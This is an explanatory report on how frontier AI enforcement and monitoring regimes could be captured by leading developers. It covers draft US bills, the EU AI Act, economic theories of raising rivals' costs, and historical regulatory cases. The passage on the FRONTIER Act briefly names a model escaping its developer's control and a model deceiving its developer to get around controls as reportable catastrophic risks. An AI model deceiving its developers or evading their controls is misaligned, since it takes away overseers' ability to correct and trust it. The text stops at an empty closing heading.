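# Preventing Incumbent Capture of Frontier AI Enforcement and Monitoring

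## What a frontier AI enforcement regime does and what capturing it means

A frontier AI enforcement regime is the set of laws, public offices and private contractors through which a government imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable AI models, checks compliance, and penalises or stops developers that do not comply. These frontier models are general-purpose systems, and laws often define them by compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Few companies can afford to build one. The incumbents are the companies already at the frontier and the suppliers and contractors tied to them. They understand the technology better than the governments trying to oversee it, and officials depend on them for data and advice.

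That dependence creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which a special interest, through its own actions, steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. An incumbent might use a safety regime against its competitors or persuade regulators to treat its own models leniently. Much of the regime is still in draft in late 2026, so legislators can still choose designs that make capture harder.

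### The stages of a regime

A regime begins with a law that sets duties. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, is a useful example because it also contains most of the later stages. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and undergo a compliance audit every year. The framework would set out how the company assesses dangerous capabilities, secures its models and responds to incidents. It must address "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model materially contributes to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the bill lists, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping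 its developer's control. A company can weaken the regime with little effort while the law is being drafted, because getting a definition narrowed removes duties that inspectors could otherwise have enforced.

A threshold then determines which companies the duties apply to. Legislators usually base it on something they can measure. The FRONTIER Act, for example, combines training compute with revenue and spending.

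Once the regime covers a company, the authority needs ways to learn what the company is doing. Registration requires the company to file its name and activities, and the authority cannot refuse the filing. Reporting requires it to send in information on a schedule or after an event. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a developer would have to report the theft of a model's trained parameters, or a model that deceived its developer to get around controls. Inspection lets officials or their contractors examine models and records for themselves. Licensing, the strongest tool, forbids an activity until the authority permits it, so a refusal or even a long delay keeps a competitor off the market.

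Some proposals add compute monitoring. Training a frontier model uses thousands of chips for weeks or longer, so the data centre's operator can see a large run under way even if the developer hasn't reported it. But several of the biggest compute providers also build models, or own shares in companies that do, so they would be monitoring their own competitors. The July FRONTIER Act uses compute as a threshold but includes no monitoring of it.

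Evaluators test the models and audit the developers. Some are public servants, like the staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department unit that evaluates AI models. Others are private, and the FRONTIER Act would have the government license independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess the largest developers. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) divides this work into two kinds in its August 2026 blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Compliance assurance checks whether a developer follows its own published framework. Adequacy assurance assesses whether the framework is good enough, and ARI would never let the government delegate that judgement.

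ARI has a point, because an evaluator can skew a judgement of adequacy without breaking any rule. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Someone has to estimate those benefits, and the developer has the best data and the strongest interest in a high estimate.

The final part of the regime is an authority that can impose penalties or halt a model. For breaches of the July bill's reporting and audit duties, the US Attorney General, and any state attorneys general who opted in, could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, while the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model by emergency order. An incumbent could escape these powers without influencing the officials who hold them, because if the evaluator is lenient enough, the officials may never learn that they had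 a reason to act.

### What counts as capture

The modern theory of regulatory capture starts with the economist George Stigler, who in 1971 challenged the assumption that governments impose regulation on unwilling industries for the public's benefit. He argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*).

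Dickinson, a law professor, applies the idea of capture to technology companies and gives the usual explanation that a bad rule's benefits are concentrated while its costs are spread thin. If a rule is worth $100 million a year to one company and costs each of 300 million people 50 cents, the public loses $150 million, more than the company gains. But the company has a strong reason to hire lobbyists, and hardly anyone will read a bill to save 50 cents. The industry's expertise adds to its advantage. Dickinson cites earlier legal scholarship on agencies that know too little about an emerging technology to regulate it alone and so turn to the industry for guidance. These arguments explain why capture is likely, but they don't show that any particular rule resulted from it.

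People disagree about what counts as capture. In a 2006 review of the research, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó distinguished a broad sense, in which special interests influence any kind of state intervention, from a narrow one, in which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies that oversee them. The broad sense suits frontier AI better, because much of the contest over regulation takes place in legislatures and standards committees before there is an agency to manipulate. But it is so loose that it includes a company persuading a senator to correct a technical error in a bill, which few people would call capture.

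*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a stricter test. It defines capture as occurring when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who alleges capture must therefore say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it in the industry's favour, and provide evidence that the industry intended this shift and worked for it. A rule that weighs more heavily on small companies does not meet the test on that ground alone, because safety testing may simply be expensive. Successful lobbying does not meet it either if the result was also good for the public.

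The test is awkward to apply to AI. People disagree about how dangerous frontier models are, so they also disagree about whether a costly testing rule is protection or a barrier to entry. Intent is also hard to document, so some real capture will go unproved. Still, the stricter test is the right one for accusations, because the looser definition would count most ordinary contact with legislators as capture. A legislature designing a regime, however, can close off an opportunity for capture without showing that anyone has used it.

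Capture takes two forms. In capture that excludes rivals, an incumbent uses rules or enforcement to burden or block its competitors, and it may welcome strict rules as long as competitors find them harder to meet. In capture that weakens rules, a regulated company obtains lenient rules or enforcement for itself. A company's lobbying for more or less regulation therefore does not, by itself, show that it is acting in the public interest.

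One enforcement body can be too strict with newcomers and too lenient with incumbents at the same time. Suppose a licensing board recruits its technical staff from two leading developers. It requires every new applicant to go through nine months of outside testing before release, but lets existing licence holders certify their own updates. Newcomers lose most of a year in a market where models go out of date within months, while the licence holders' newest models reach the public without any outside testing.

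A remedy for one form of capture can also worsen the other. Dickinson's answer to capture is to legislate rarely and rely on general law, such as liability for harm. That would deprive incumbents of special rules to use against newcomers, but it would also give an incumbent that wanted no safety rules the outcome it sought.

### What is law and what is proposal in late 2026

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a statute requiring a licence to develop or release a frontier model, and neither operates a full system for monitoring compute. There is not yet a complete regime that could be captured, only parts of one that differ greatly in legal force.

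Three US states have binding frontier AI laws: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). These are mainly transparency laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks. ARI criticizes them for not guaranteeing that a framework meets any standard of adequacy, so a developer with a weak framework can still fully comply.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, reaches further. As adopted, it gives the European Commission enforcement powers over general-purpose models from August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and call on a provider to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most capable models must notify the Commission but do not need its approval before release, so the requirement is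 closer to registration than to licensing. National governments are filling in other parts of the Act. *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) lists an Italian decree of September 2026 on liability.

The main US federal instrument is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". It also directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer helps the government choose these partners, which get the model early, partly to strengthen the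 security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore come before a restricted release, which may be well before the public one.

An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days for review, according to the trade publication TechTarget. The cut suits developers, but that alone does not prove capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, which also requires evidence that developers pressed for the cut and that the public needed the longer review.

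Under the order's licensing clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. The agencies carrying out the section therefore cannot use it to impose one. The clause does not forbid licensing in general, and it could not stop Congress from creating a licence by statute.

Two other features matter more for capture. The benchmarking process is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether the threshold favours anyone. The order also creates no rights that private parties can enforce against the government in court, so a company that lost out under the framework could not use the order as grounds to sue. By August 3 the White House had invited AI companies to review the framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Such consultation is ordinary and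 often useful, but it gives those companies a say that outsiders to the talks lack.

In practice, the administration seems to have gone beyond the text. ARI wrote in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on criteria it had not specified. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in December, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. By contrast, King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the July FRONTIER Act, describes the status quo as "zero requirement of federal oversight". These accounts are compatible if companies are yielding to pressure that has no statutory basis. ARI campaigns for statutory rules, so it has a reason to stress how arbitrary the current system is. But if ARI and Hashim are right, the country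 has something close to a licensing system, though no law establishes one. Such an arrangement may be easier to capture than a formal one, because a company that suspected favouritism would have no published criteria to judge the decision against and no obvious place to appeal.

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX joined a White House accord on internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* treats the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. In December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each of the six agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and they set no deadline for completing the audits.

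General law still applies to all of these companies. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The commission's chairman is also a vice chair of the White House task force that negotiated the audit dates with the same two companies.

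Everything else at the federal level is a proposal. The July FRONTIER Act had six sponsors from both parties. The House referred it to two committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two lead authors, has since produced a revised version. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, is still in talks with her but has not formally joined the revision, according to Hashim and colleagues. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July text would have barred states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting obligations for catastrophic risk.

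Hashim and colleagues identify two rivals to it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a true licensing regime, in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI limit the inputs to frontier development, which presumably include compute. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. All three bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

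None of them is close to becoming law. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The November elections then gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January, and their sponsors must introduce them again. Even then, any of these bills will need Republican votes, because 56 senators are four short of the number needed to end a filibuster and neither majority is large enough to override a veto.

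## How safety rules can shut out competitors

A government rule that raises a company's production costs usually reduces its profits, but the company can still gain if the rule raises its competitors' costs more. Critics who accuse AI companies of wanting regulation for selfish reasons usually have this possibility in mind. Economists worked out the conditions for it in the early 1980s.

### When a costly rule raises profits

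*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) examines how a dominant company can harm its competitors without cutting its own prices. Selling at a loss until rivals give up is expensive, and the biggest seller loses money fastest. If the company raises its rivals' costs instead, they produce less, so it can raise its price or take market share at once, even if no rival closes. It might do this by buying up a scarce input, starting an advertising contest that smaller companies can't afford, or using regulation. Salop and Scheffman point out that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

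A company can profit from a safety standard even when the standard raises its own costs. Suppose a market leader sells one million units a year at $100 each, and each unit costs $80 on average to make, so it earns $20 million. A new safety rule adds $3 to its average cost. The rule adds more than that to its smaller competitors' costs, so they cut production and the market price rises by $5. If the leader still sells one million units, it now earns $22 on each, or $22 million. In general, a company gains from a costly rule when the price at which it can sell its existing output rises by more than its average cost.

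How far the price rises depends on the market. Salop and Scheffman model a dominant company that sets the price and a "fringe" of small competitors, each of which produces until the price only just covers the cost of one more unit (its marginal cost). If a rule raises the fringe's marginal cost by ΔMC, the price at which the leader can sell its old output rises by

ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εₛ)]

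Here ε measures how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises, εₛ measures how strongly the fringe's output responds to price, and σ is the leader's market share. If the leader has 60% of the market, εₛ is 2 and ε is 0.5, a rule that adds $10 to the fringe's marginal cost lets the leader charge $6.15 more. The leader profits if its own average cost rises by less than that. If buyers are four times as sensitive to price, the price increase falls to $2.86. An AI company would therefore have less to gain from such a rule if its customers could easily switch to a free open-weight model that the rule doesn't cover.

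Many safety duties are closer to a fixed cost than to one that grows with the number of customers. A developer has to write a safety framework, hire security staff and pay an auditor whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose this costs $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and 40% for one that takes in $50 million.

A fixed cost doesn't make the next unit more expensive to produce, so a competitor that survives has no direct reason to raise its prices. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs. Fixed costs reduce competition by driving out small competitors or deterring others from entering. A leader with $10 billion of sales can then recover the whole $20 million by raising prices only 0.2%, provided customers stay.

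The percentages overstate the danger for some AI developers. A young company often runs on its investors' money, and one that can pay for a frontier training run can probably pay for an audit too. Companies some way behind the frontier are more at risk, if the law covers them. Exemptions for small developers can protect them, but Ball (2025) warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a fixed threshold covers more companies as the technology advances, including some that may be unable to comply. The rule could then begin to exclude competitors even if nobody had lobbied to change it.

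Some opponents of AI audits would rely on liability for harm instead. In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), the columnist Erick Erickson argues that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of audits and a startup can't, whereas liability grows with what a product does. He is probably right about audits, though he gives no figures. But liability can also favor large companies, because a judgment that a large developer could pay out of a month's revenue might bankrupt a small one.

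A safety rule can hurt small companies, enrich the market leader and still benefit the public. If a rule only raises costs, buyers pay more for the same product. But Salop and Scheffman allow for cases in which the change that raises costs also makes the product more attractive, and consumers may then be better off even at a higher price. The profit condition therefore identifies who has a motive to support a rule, but it doesn't establish whether the rule is worth having.

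### Bootleggers and Baptists

Few legislators would vote for a bill whose stated purpose was to protect the market leader, so a company that wants such a bill needs a better argument than its own profits. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains how that argument can come from a group with a different motive. Baptists campaigned for laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because the closures shut down their legal competition. The Baptists gave legislators a respectable reason to vote yes, and the bootleggers profited without the two groups ever having to meet.

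Yandle, an economist, was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. He had joined another federal body in 1976 to review proposed regulations and expected to teach regulators some economics. He was surprised that many of them already knew it, and more surprised that industry representatives didn't always oppose costly rules. Some were even afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them. He concluded that regulators were minimising their own difficulties, such as the risk of mistakes, the trouble of enforcement and the anger of legislators. One simple rule for everybody reduces those difficulties and looks fair, but when compliance is mostly a fixed cost, it weighs most on small companies.

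Once a company has paid to comply, it has a reason to defend the rule. The economist W. Kip Viscusi saw this in the federal limit on cotton dust in textile mills. By 1992, he wrote, the large companies had complied and no longer asked for changes, "presumably" because the capital cost kept newcomers out. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) quotes the passage to question its logic, since Viscusi inferred the companies' motive from their silence. Dickinson offers a less sinister explanation for why rules outlive their purpose, arguing that changing a regulation has become so slow and legally risky that agencies avoid trying.

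Yandle's theory is easy to overuse. Almost any rule benefits somebody, so a determined critic can find a bootlegger behind nearly every one. Yandle himself called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999). It also doesn't address whether the Baptists were right about alcohol. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that some companies will support safety rules for commercial reasons, but it can't show whether the people warning about dangerous models are mistaken.

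### The big packers and meat inspection

The Meat Inspection Act of 1906 is one of the most disputed examples. In the traditional account, Congress acted because Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* horrified the public with its description of the filth in Chicago's packing plants. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in 1963 that the big packers had wanted the law because it would burden their small competitors. In *Playing the Defense*, Newman (2024) defends a modified version of Kolko's argument. Newman is a fellow of the Mises Institute, a libertarian organisation, and consistently criticises the reformers' motives more harshly than the packers' products, but he documents the lobbying in detail.

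The packers Armour, Swift and Morris had already dealt with federal inspection. Congress had introduced it in 1890 and 1891, largely to persuade European governments to lift their bans on American pork. Taxpayers paid for it, the inspecting bureau spent most of its budget on the larger companies, and inspected meat sold for slightly more. But inspectors also condemned diseased animals, a loss that uninspected competitors escaped. The big packers disliked this loss enough to sell condemned meat secretly, until Congress introduced penalties in 1895.

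The meatpackers did not start the 1906 campaign for a new inspection law. Senator Albert Beveridge wrote a bill that required packers to pay for their own inspection, and the Senate passed it in May. The packers fought it, and their allies on the House Agriculture Committee worked with company executives on a substitute that kept taxpayer funding. Thomas Wilson of Morris & Co. told the committee that the packers would accept any number of inspectors, "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also complained that small companies, which had no losses from condemned animals, had "a tremendous advantage". Congress gave the packers most of what they wanted. The final act required publicly funded inspection of all meat for interstate or foreign trade and let the Department of Agriculture set sanitary standards.

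The packers' support was partly a response to worse alternatives. Sales had fallen after *The Jungle*, and President Roosevelt said in a message printed in *Conditions in Chicago Stock Yards* (1906) that he would restrict the government's inspection labels on canned meat unless Congress extended inspection to every stage of preparation. A packer who hated regulation might still have preferred the House bill to losing the label.

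Newman describes several ways the act then hurt small packers. They had to rebuild their plants and buy separate machinery for different products, while the big companies' newer plants needed fewer changes. Small packers also now lost condemned animals. Inspectors were scarce too. If the department thought a plant too small to justify sending one, it could make the owner stop interstate trade, even though nobody had found anything wrong with the meat. A law requiring every frontier model to pass a government evaluation could shut out small developers in the same way if CAISI had only enough staff to test a few companies' models. Public funding would help small developers only if the evaluators had time to test their models.

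The effect on entry is less certain than Newman suggests. He reports that the number of interstate meatpackers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910, and the sources he cites for the passage include the packers' own trade journal. But Farrington (1908), in *The Need of State and Municipal Meat Inspection to Supplement Federal Inspection*, reported that the government's count of inspected plants rose from 163 in the year to June 1906 to 708 in the year after. Both sets of figures may be correct, because one company could own several plants. In that case, the fall in the number of companies doesn't show how many plants closed. A company could also give up interstate trade and keep selling locally. Farrington, who was assistant chief of the inspecting bureau, estimated that butchers slaughtered nearly five million cattle without federal inspection in 1907, about two-fifths of all cattle slaughtered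 off the farm.

The big packers seem to have gained ground for a while. Their share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60% in 1908 to 69% in 1919, though wartime demand may explain part of the increase. Any barrier the act created did not keep competitors out once technology changed. By 1929, the big packers' share had fallen to 58%, after refrigerated trucks let companies slaughter animals closer to the farm and grocery stores began buying directly from small packers.

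The case for calling the act capture is weakest on whether the act served the public interest. Farrington cites an Indiana health board survey of 327 slaughterhouses outside federal inspection, of which only 23 met the state's sanitary standard. A butcher at another uninspected slaughterhouse said that men brought their animals there because federal inspectors would condemn sick cattle. Farrington was arguing for more inspection and had reason to pick the worst examples, but the Indiana figures came from a state board. At least some small butchers were avoiding inspection that the public had good reason to require. Newman replies that cooking made most diseased meat safe and that a review commission thought several of the condemnation rules could be relaxed without danger, but he concedes that federal regulation improved the quality of meat.

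To ease the burden on small companies, Farrington also proposed that cities build municipal slaughterhouses, where local butchers would share the hot water, refrigeration and machinery that only large packers could afford alone. Germany had more than 600. Without this competition, Farrington warned, the large packers would control the meat supply. The proposal would lower the cost of meeting the safety standard without changing the standard itself. A publicly funded testing laboratory, open to any developer, could do the same for AI.

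Other historians give the packers a smaller role. Libecap (1991), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, links the 1891 law to the worries of local slaughterhouses, which were losing business to cheap refrigerated beef from Chicago, and of farmers who sold animals to the packers. Small companies were also trying to raise their large rivals' costs. In 1889, local butchers lobbied twenty state legislatures to require that inspectors see out-of-state animals alive, a condition that beef slaughtered in Chicago could not meet.

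*The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) uses legislative history and statistical evidence to study the Pure Food and Drugs Act, which Congress passed in the same year as the meat law. It finds that some producers wanted an advantage over competitors, reformers wanted consumers to know what they were buying, and journalists and their allies in the bureaucracy influenced the timing. This combination of motives and influences is a better model for the meat law too. The packers' self-interest is well documented, but it explains the amendments much better than it explains why Congress acted at all.

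### Airlines, toys, tobacco and personal data

The airline case is much clearer evidence of blocked entry, but the rule involved wasn't a safety rule. Under a 1938 law that the established airlines supported, a company needed a certificate from the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly an interstate route. In 40 years, the board never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline). Erickson cites this record as proof that the airlines controlled the board.

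Forty years without one approval is hard to explain as caution, but it doesn't show that the airlines controlled the officials. Congress had told the board to grant a certificate only where the public "convenience and necessity" required the service. Existing airlines could argue at every hearing that the public was already well served, and an honest official might have agreed. If so, the fault lay in the test Congress wrote. A frontier AI licence could repeat the mistake if it let officials ask whether the market needs another developer, when the only relevant question is whether the model is safe. The airline system lasted until 1978. Yandle attributes its end to rising fuel prices, new aircraft, population shifts and published research on the effects of regulation, and gives some credit to Alfred Kahn, the economist who chaired the board in 1977 and 1978.

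Toy testing is a closer parallel to AI. In 2007 Mattel and other companies recalled millions of toys, many of them because of lead paint. Congress responded in 2008 by requiring manufacturers of children's products to have them tested by independent laboratories. The law let a manufacturer use its own laboratory if the Consumer Product Safety Commission was satisfied that managers could not influence the results, and the commission approved several of Mattel's in 2009. Small toymakers had no laboratories of their own, so they had to pay for outside tests. If a test costs $1,000 per design, it adds $10 to the cost of each toy in a batch of 100, but only a tenth of a cent in a run of one million.

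Small toymakers protested, and in 2011 Congress relaxed the testing rules for products made in small batches. The unequal terms are clear from the law itself, but it is much less clear how many small companies closed because of them. Lead in toys was a real danger, but the law let one of the companies whose recalls had prompted it test its own products, while competitors with no recalls had to pay outsiders. An AI regime would have the same defect if it accepted the largest developers' internal evaluations but required everyone else to use a private evaluator.

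The 2009 law that put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) fits Yandle's theory almost exactly. Leading anti-smoking groups campaigned for it, and so did Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro and the largest US cigarette company. Its main competitors, Reynolds American and Lorillard, opposed it. Limits on advertising do the least harm to well-known brands, and the law let existing cigarettes stay on sale while new ones needed the agency's permission. The coalition is a matter of public record, but the law's effect on competition is much harder to measure because smoking was already in decline and e-cigarettes later drew away customers. The barrier to new cigarettes that protects old brands may also be good for public health.

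By contrast, there are good measurements of the market around the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, but little sign that the companies that gained from it wanted it. Big American technology companies had lobbied against parts of it. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics services, that thousands of large websites used. Websites dropped vendors when enforcement began, but they were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so the market became more concentrated and Google and Facebook gained relative share. Most of the overall change had faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted longer in advertising. Websites probably favored well-known vendors because they seemed less legally risky. Customers of AI companies might react the same way to a new liability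 or audit rule, which would help even incumbents that had opposed it.

These cases are not a fair sample of safety regulation. Writers looking for capture picked most of them, and they had little reason to include rules that an industry fought, lost and then obeyed. Incumbents often fight safety rules. The Chicago packers lobbied in 1884 against creating the bureau that later inspected their meat, and two of the three largest cigarette companies opposed the 2009 law. Some rules can also be explained without a hidden beneficiary. *The "Tuberculous Cattle Trust"* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2004) examines the federal response to tuberculosis in cattle, which in 1900 was a growing threat to people as well as animals. It concludes that the regulations arose from genuine health concerns. Early private and state measures had often made things worse by increasing the incentive to sell diseased animals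 across state lines, and one dealer exposed thousands of herds and families to the disease.

### Why an honest regulator may favour older companies

Stigler, whose theory of capture started this literature, advised researchers to infer a regulation's purpose from its effects. On this view, if large companies gain from a regulation, they probably arranged it. Carpenter thinks this inference is wrong. Large drug companies did get faster approvals from the FDA, but he set out to show that they would get them even if the agency were not captured at all.

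His model gives every company the same political influence. The agency has to decide when to approve a new drug, and it can't easily reverse an approval or repair its reputation if the drug harms people. It learns about the danger from trials. By time *t* the harm observed is

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where μ is the drug's true danger and σz(t) is random noise. The agency uses X to estimate μ, and at each moment it can approve the drug or wait for more data. Waiting annoys patients who want the drug, but it also buys information. The agency therefore holds out until the drug looks safe enough to justify giving up the chance to learn more.

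This favors companies that have submitted many drugs. The agency already knows roughly how safe their products tend to be, so it has less to learn by waiting and decides sooner. Carpenter proves that the expected approval time falls as the number of past submissions rises. A company can keep this advantage even with a worse than average safety record, because the agency may still be less uncertain about its products than about those of a company with no record.

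Patients press the agency hardest to approve the first treatment for a disease. Once it does, the pressure drops, and a later drug can expect a longer review even if it works better. Large companies are often first because they have more capital, and they can more easily survive a delay that would cripple a startup.

The evidence Carpenter cites is consistent with the model. Mary Olson studied drugs approved from 1990 to 1992 and found that the FDA approved drugs faster for companies with more employees, research spending and applications, after allowing for clinical differences and the priority it gave each drug. A government audit in 1995 also found faster reviews for companies that submitted more drugs. But a captured agency might well produce the same pattern, so Carpenter proposes ways to distinguish the two explanations. If familiarity is responsible, the advantage of size should shrink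 or vanish once researchers account for past submissions. Companies' safety reputations should affect their results. And the first drug for a disease should gain most where patients are well organised, regardless of the producers' political strength.

Carpenter acknowledges that the model has limits. It takes the flow of applications as given, although companies choose what to submit with the agency's standards in mind. It also assumes a regulator that learns very well, and the familiarity result may fail if officials cling to their first impression of a company. The model does not rule out capture at any real agency, since a company with both political influence and a long record would have both advantages.

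Any new office evaluating frontier AI will know a handful of leading developers far better than anyone else. Its honest doubts about a newcomer's first model will take time to resolve, and the model will go out of date in the meantime. Carpenter warns that regulators would treat large and small companies unequally even if they were strictly insulated from politics. He also suspects that staff turnover hurts small companies more, because a large company can rely on its public reputation when the officials who knew it leave. Rotating evaluators to keep them independent could therefore slow newcomers down. An office could offset some of this by publishing in advance what evidence it requires and by testing a newcomer's smaller models early, so that the company has a record before it submits the model its business depends on.

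## How leading AI companies influence the rules

The leading AI companies try to influence the rules by lobbying legislators, drafting bills, funding election campaigns and publishing long essays on how governments should regulate them. A government that knows less than they do needs some of their help, so their involvement alone is poor evidence of capture. A regulator can also favor established companies without being asked to.

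### Channels of influence

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from academia, government and civil society about US policy on general-purpose AI. They asked which outcomes would amount to capture and how companies were trying to achieve them. They define capture much as Carpenter and Moss do.

Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other channel. A company sets the agenda when it steers officials toward some problems and away from others, or when it supplies the measurements everyone ends up using. For example, if a developer publishes a test of whether models can help with biological weapons, and an agency without its own test adopts it, the developer has chosen the standard for its own product without lobbying anyone.

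Advocacy aimed at legislators came up in 13 of Wei and colleagues' interviews with experts. Ten experts described academic capture, in which companies direct research or promote particular researchers, who may then influence policymakers. Nine described information management, in which a company that knows more than the government decides what information to release and when. The paper also discusses cultural capture, in which officials side with people they know socially, admire or see as part of their own group. Wei and colleagues call this channel less clear-cut because a company can benefit from such ties without having created them.

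These counts show how many experts raised each channel, not how much policy it changed. Industry was not among the groups interviewed, so the study records how outsiders see the companies. It also predates the labs' detailed 2026 proposals. Still, it shows that these experts worried mainly about weak rules, no rules, or rules that overemphasize some goals at the expense of others, whereas most commentators on AI use "regulatory capture" to mean incumbents backing strict rules to keep newcomers out.

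Safety arguments can also serve that second purpose. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Yew and Judge on this risk. When a debate depends on technical claims about safety, binding oversight can give way to voluntary standards that suit the developers. A developer might argue, for example, that only specialists can tell whether a model is dangerous, so they should write a voluntary standard before Congress writes a binding one. It may be true that only specialists can tell, but many of them work for the developers, and a voluntary standard lets a company leave when compliance becomes expensive.

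Tran and colleagues tested the theory of information capture, which holds that well-resourced companies gain influence by submitting more technical material than anyone else can match. The researchers gathered 13,698 public comments on 40 requests about AI issued by ten federal agencies. Removing short comments, mass mailings and unreadable files left 2,664. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared businesses with universities, governments and civil society groups.

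Businesses cited less evidence than other types of commenters in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. Every type of commenter cited its own work, but a few organizations accounted for more than half of these self-citations.

The result is evidence against the idea that companies capture agencies through public comments alone. It is weaker evidence about technical information in general, because the researchers left out reports that commenters appended to their submissions. A company that attached its own 60-page study without citing other work would have appeared to provide almost no technical information. The study also measures what agencies received, not what they did with it. Earlier research on how agencies use comments is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite studies in which businesses had disproportionate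 influence on final rules. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Neither kind of study covers private meetings.

### Lobbying and campaign money

The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, and industry organizations hired 85% of them. OpenAI disclosed $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic disclosed $720,000. Each company spent roughly $3 million in 2025. Meta spent about $26 million that year, but that figure covers all its lobbying, including on children's safety and privacy, so most of the money may have had little to do with frontier models.

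Campaign spending is larger and more openly aimed against regulation. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own committees to support state candidates friendly to the industry. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

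This spending shows that incumbents are divided over regulation, as the cigarette companies were in 2009. The known commitments against strict rules are several times larger than Anthropic's donation. A company's political spending may also seem to conflict with its published proposals. OpenAI has proposed a federal plan that includes duties for developers, while its president funds a campaign against state laws. The two positions are consistent if the aim is a single federal law that replaces the state ones. Such a law might simplify the rules or weaken them for everybody, depending on what Congress puts in it.

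### What the labs want, and who would pay

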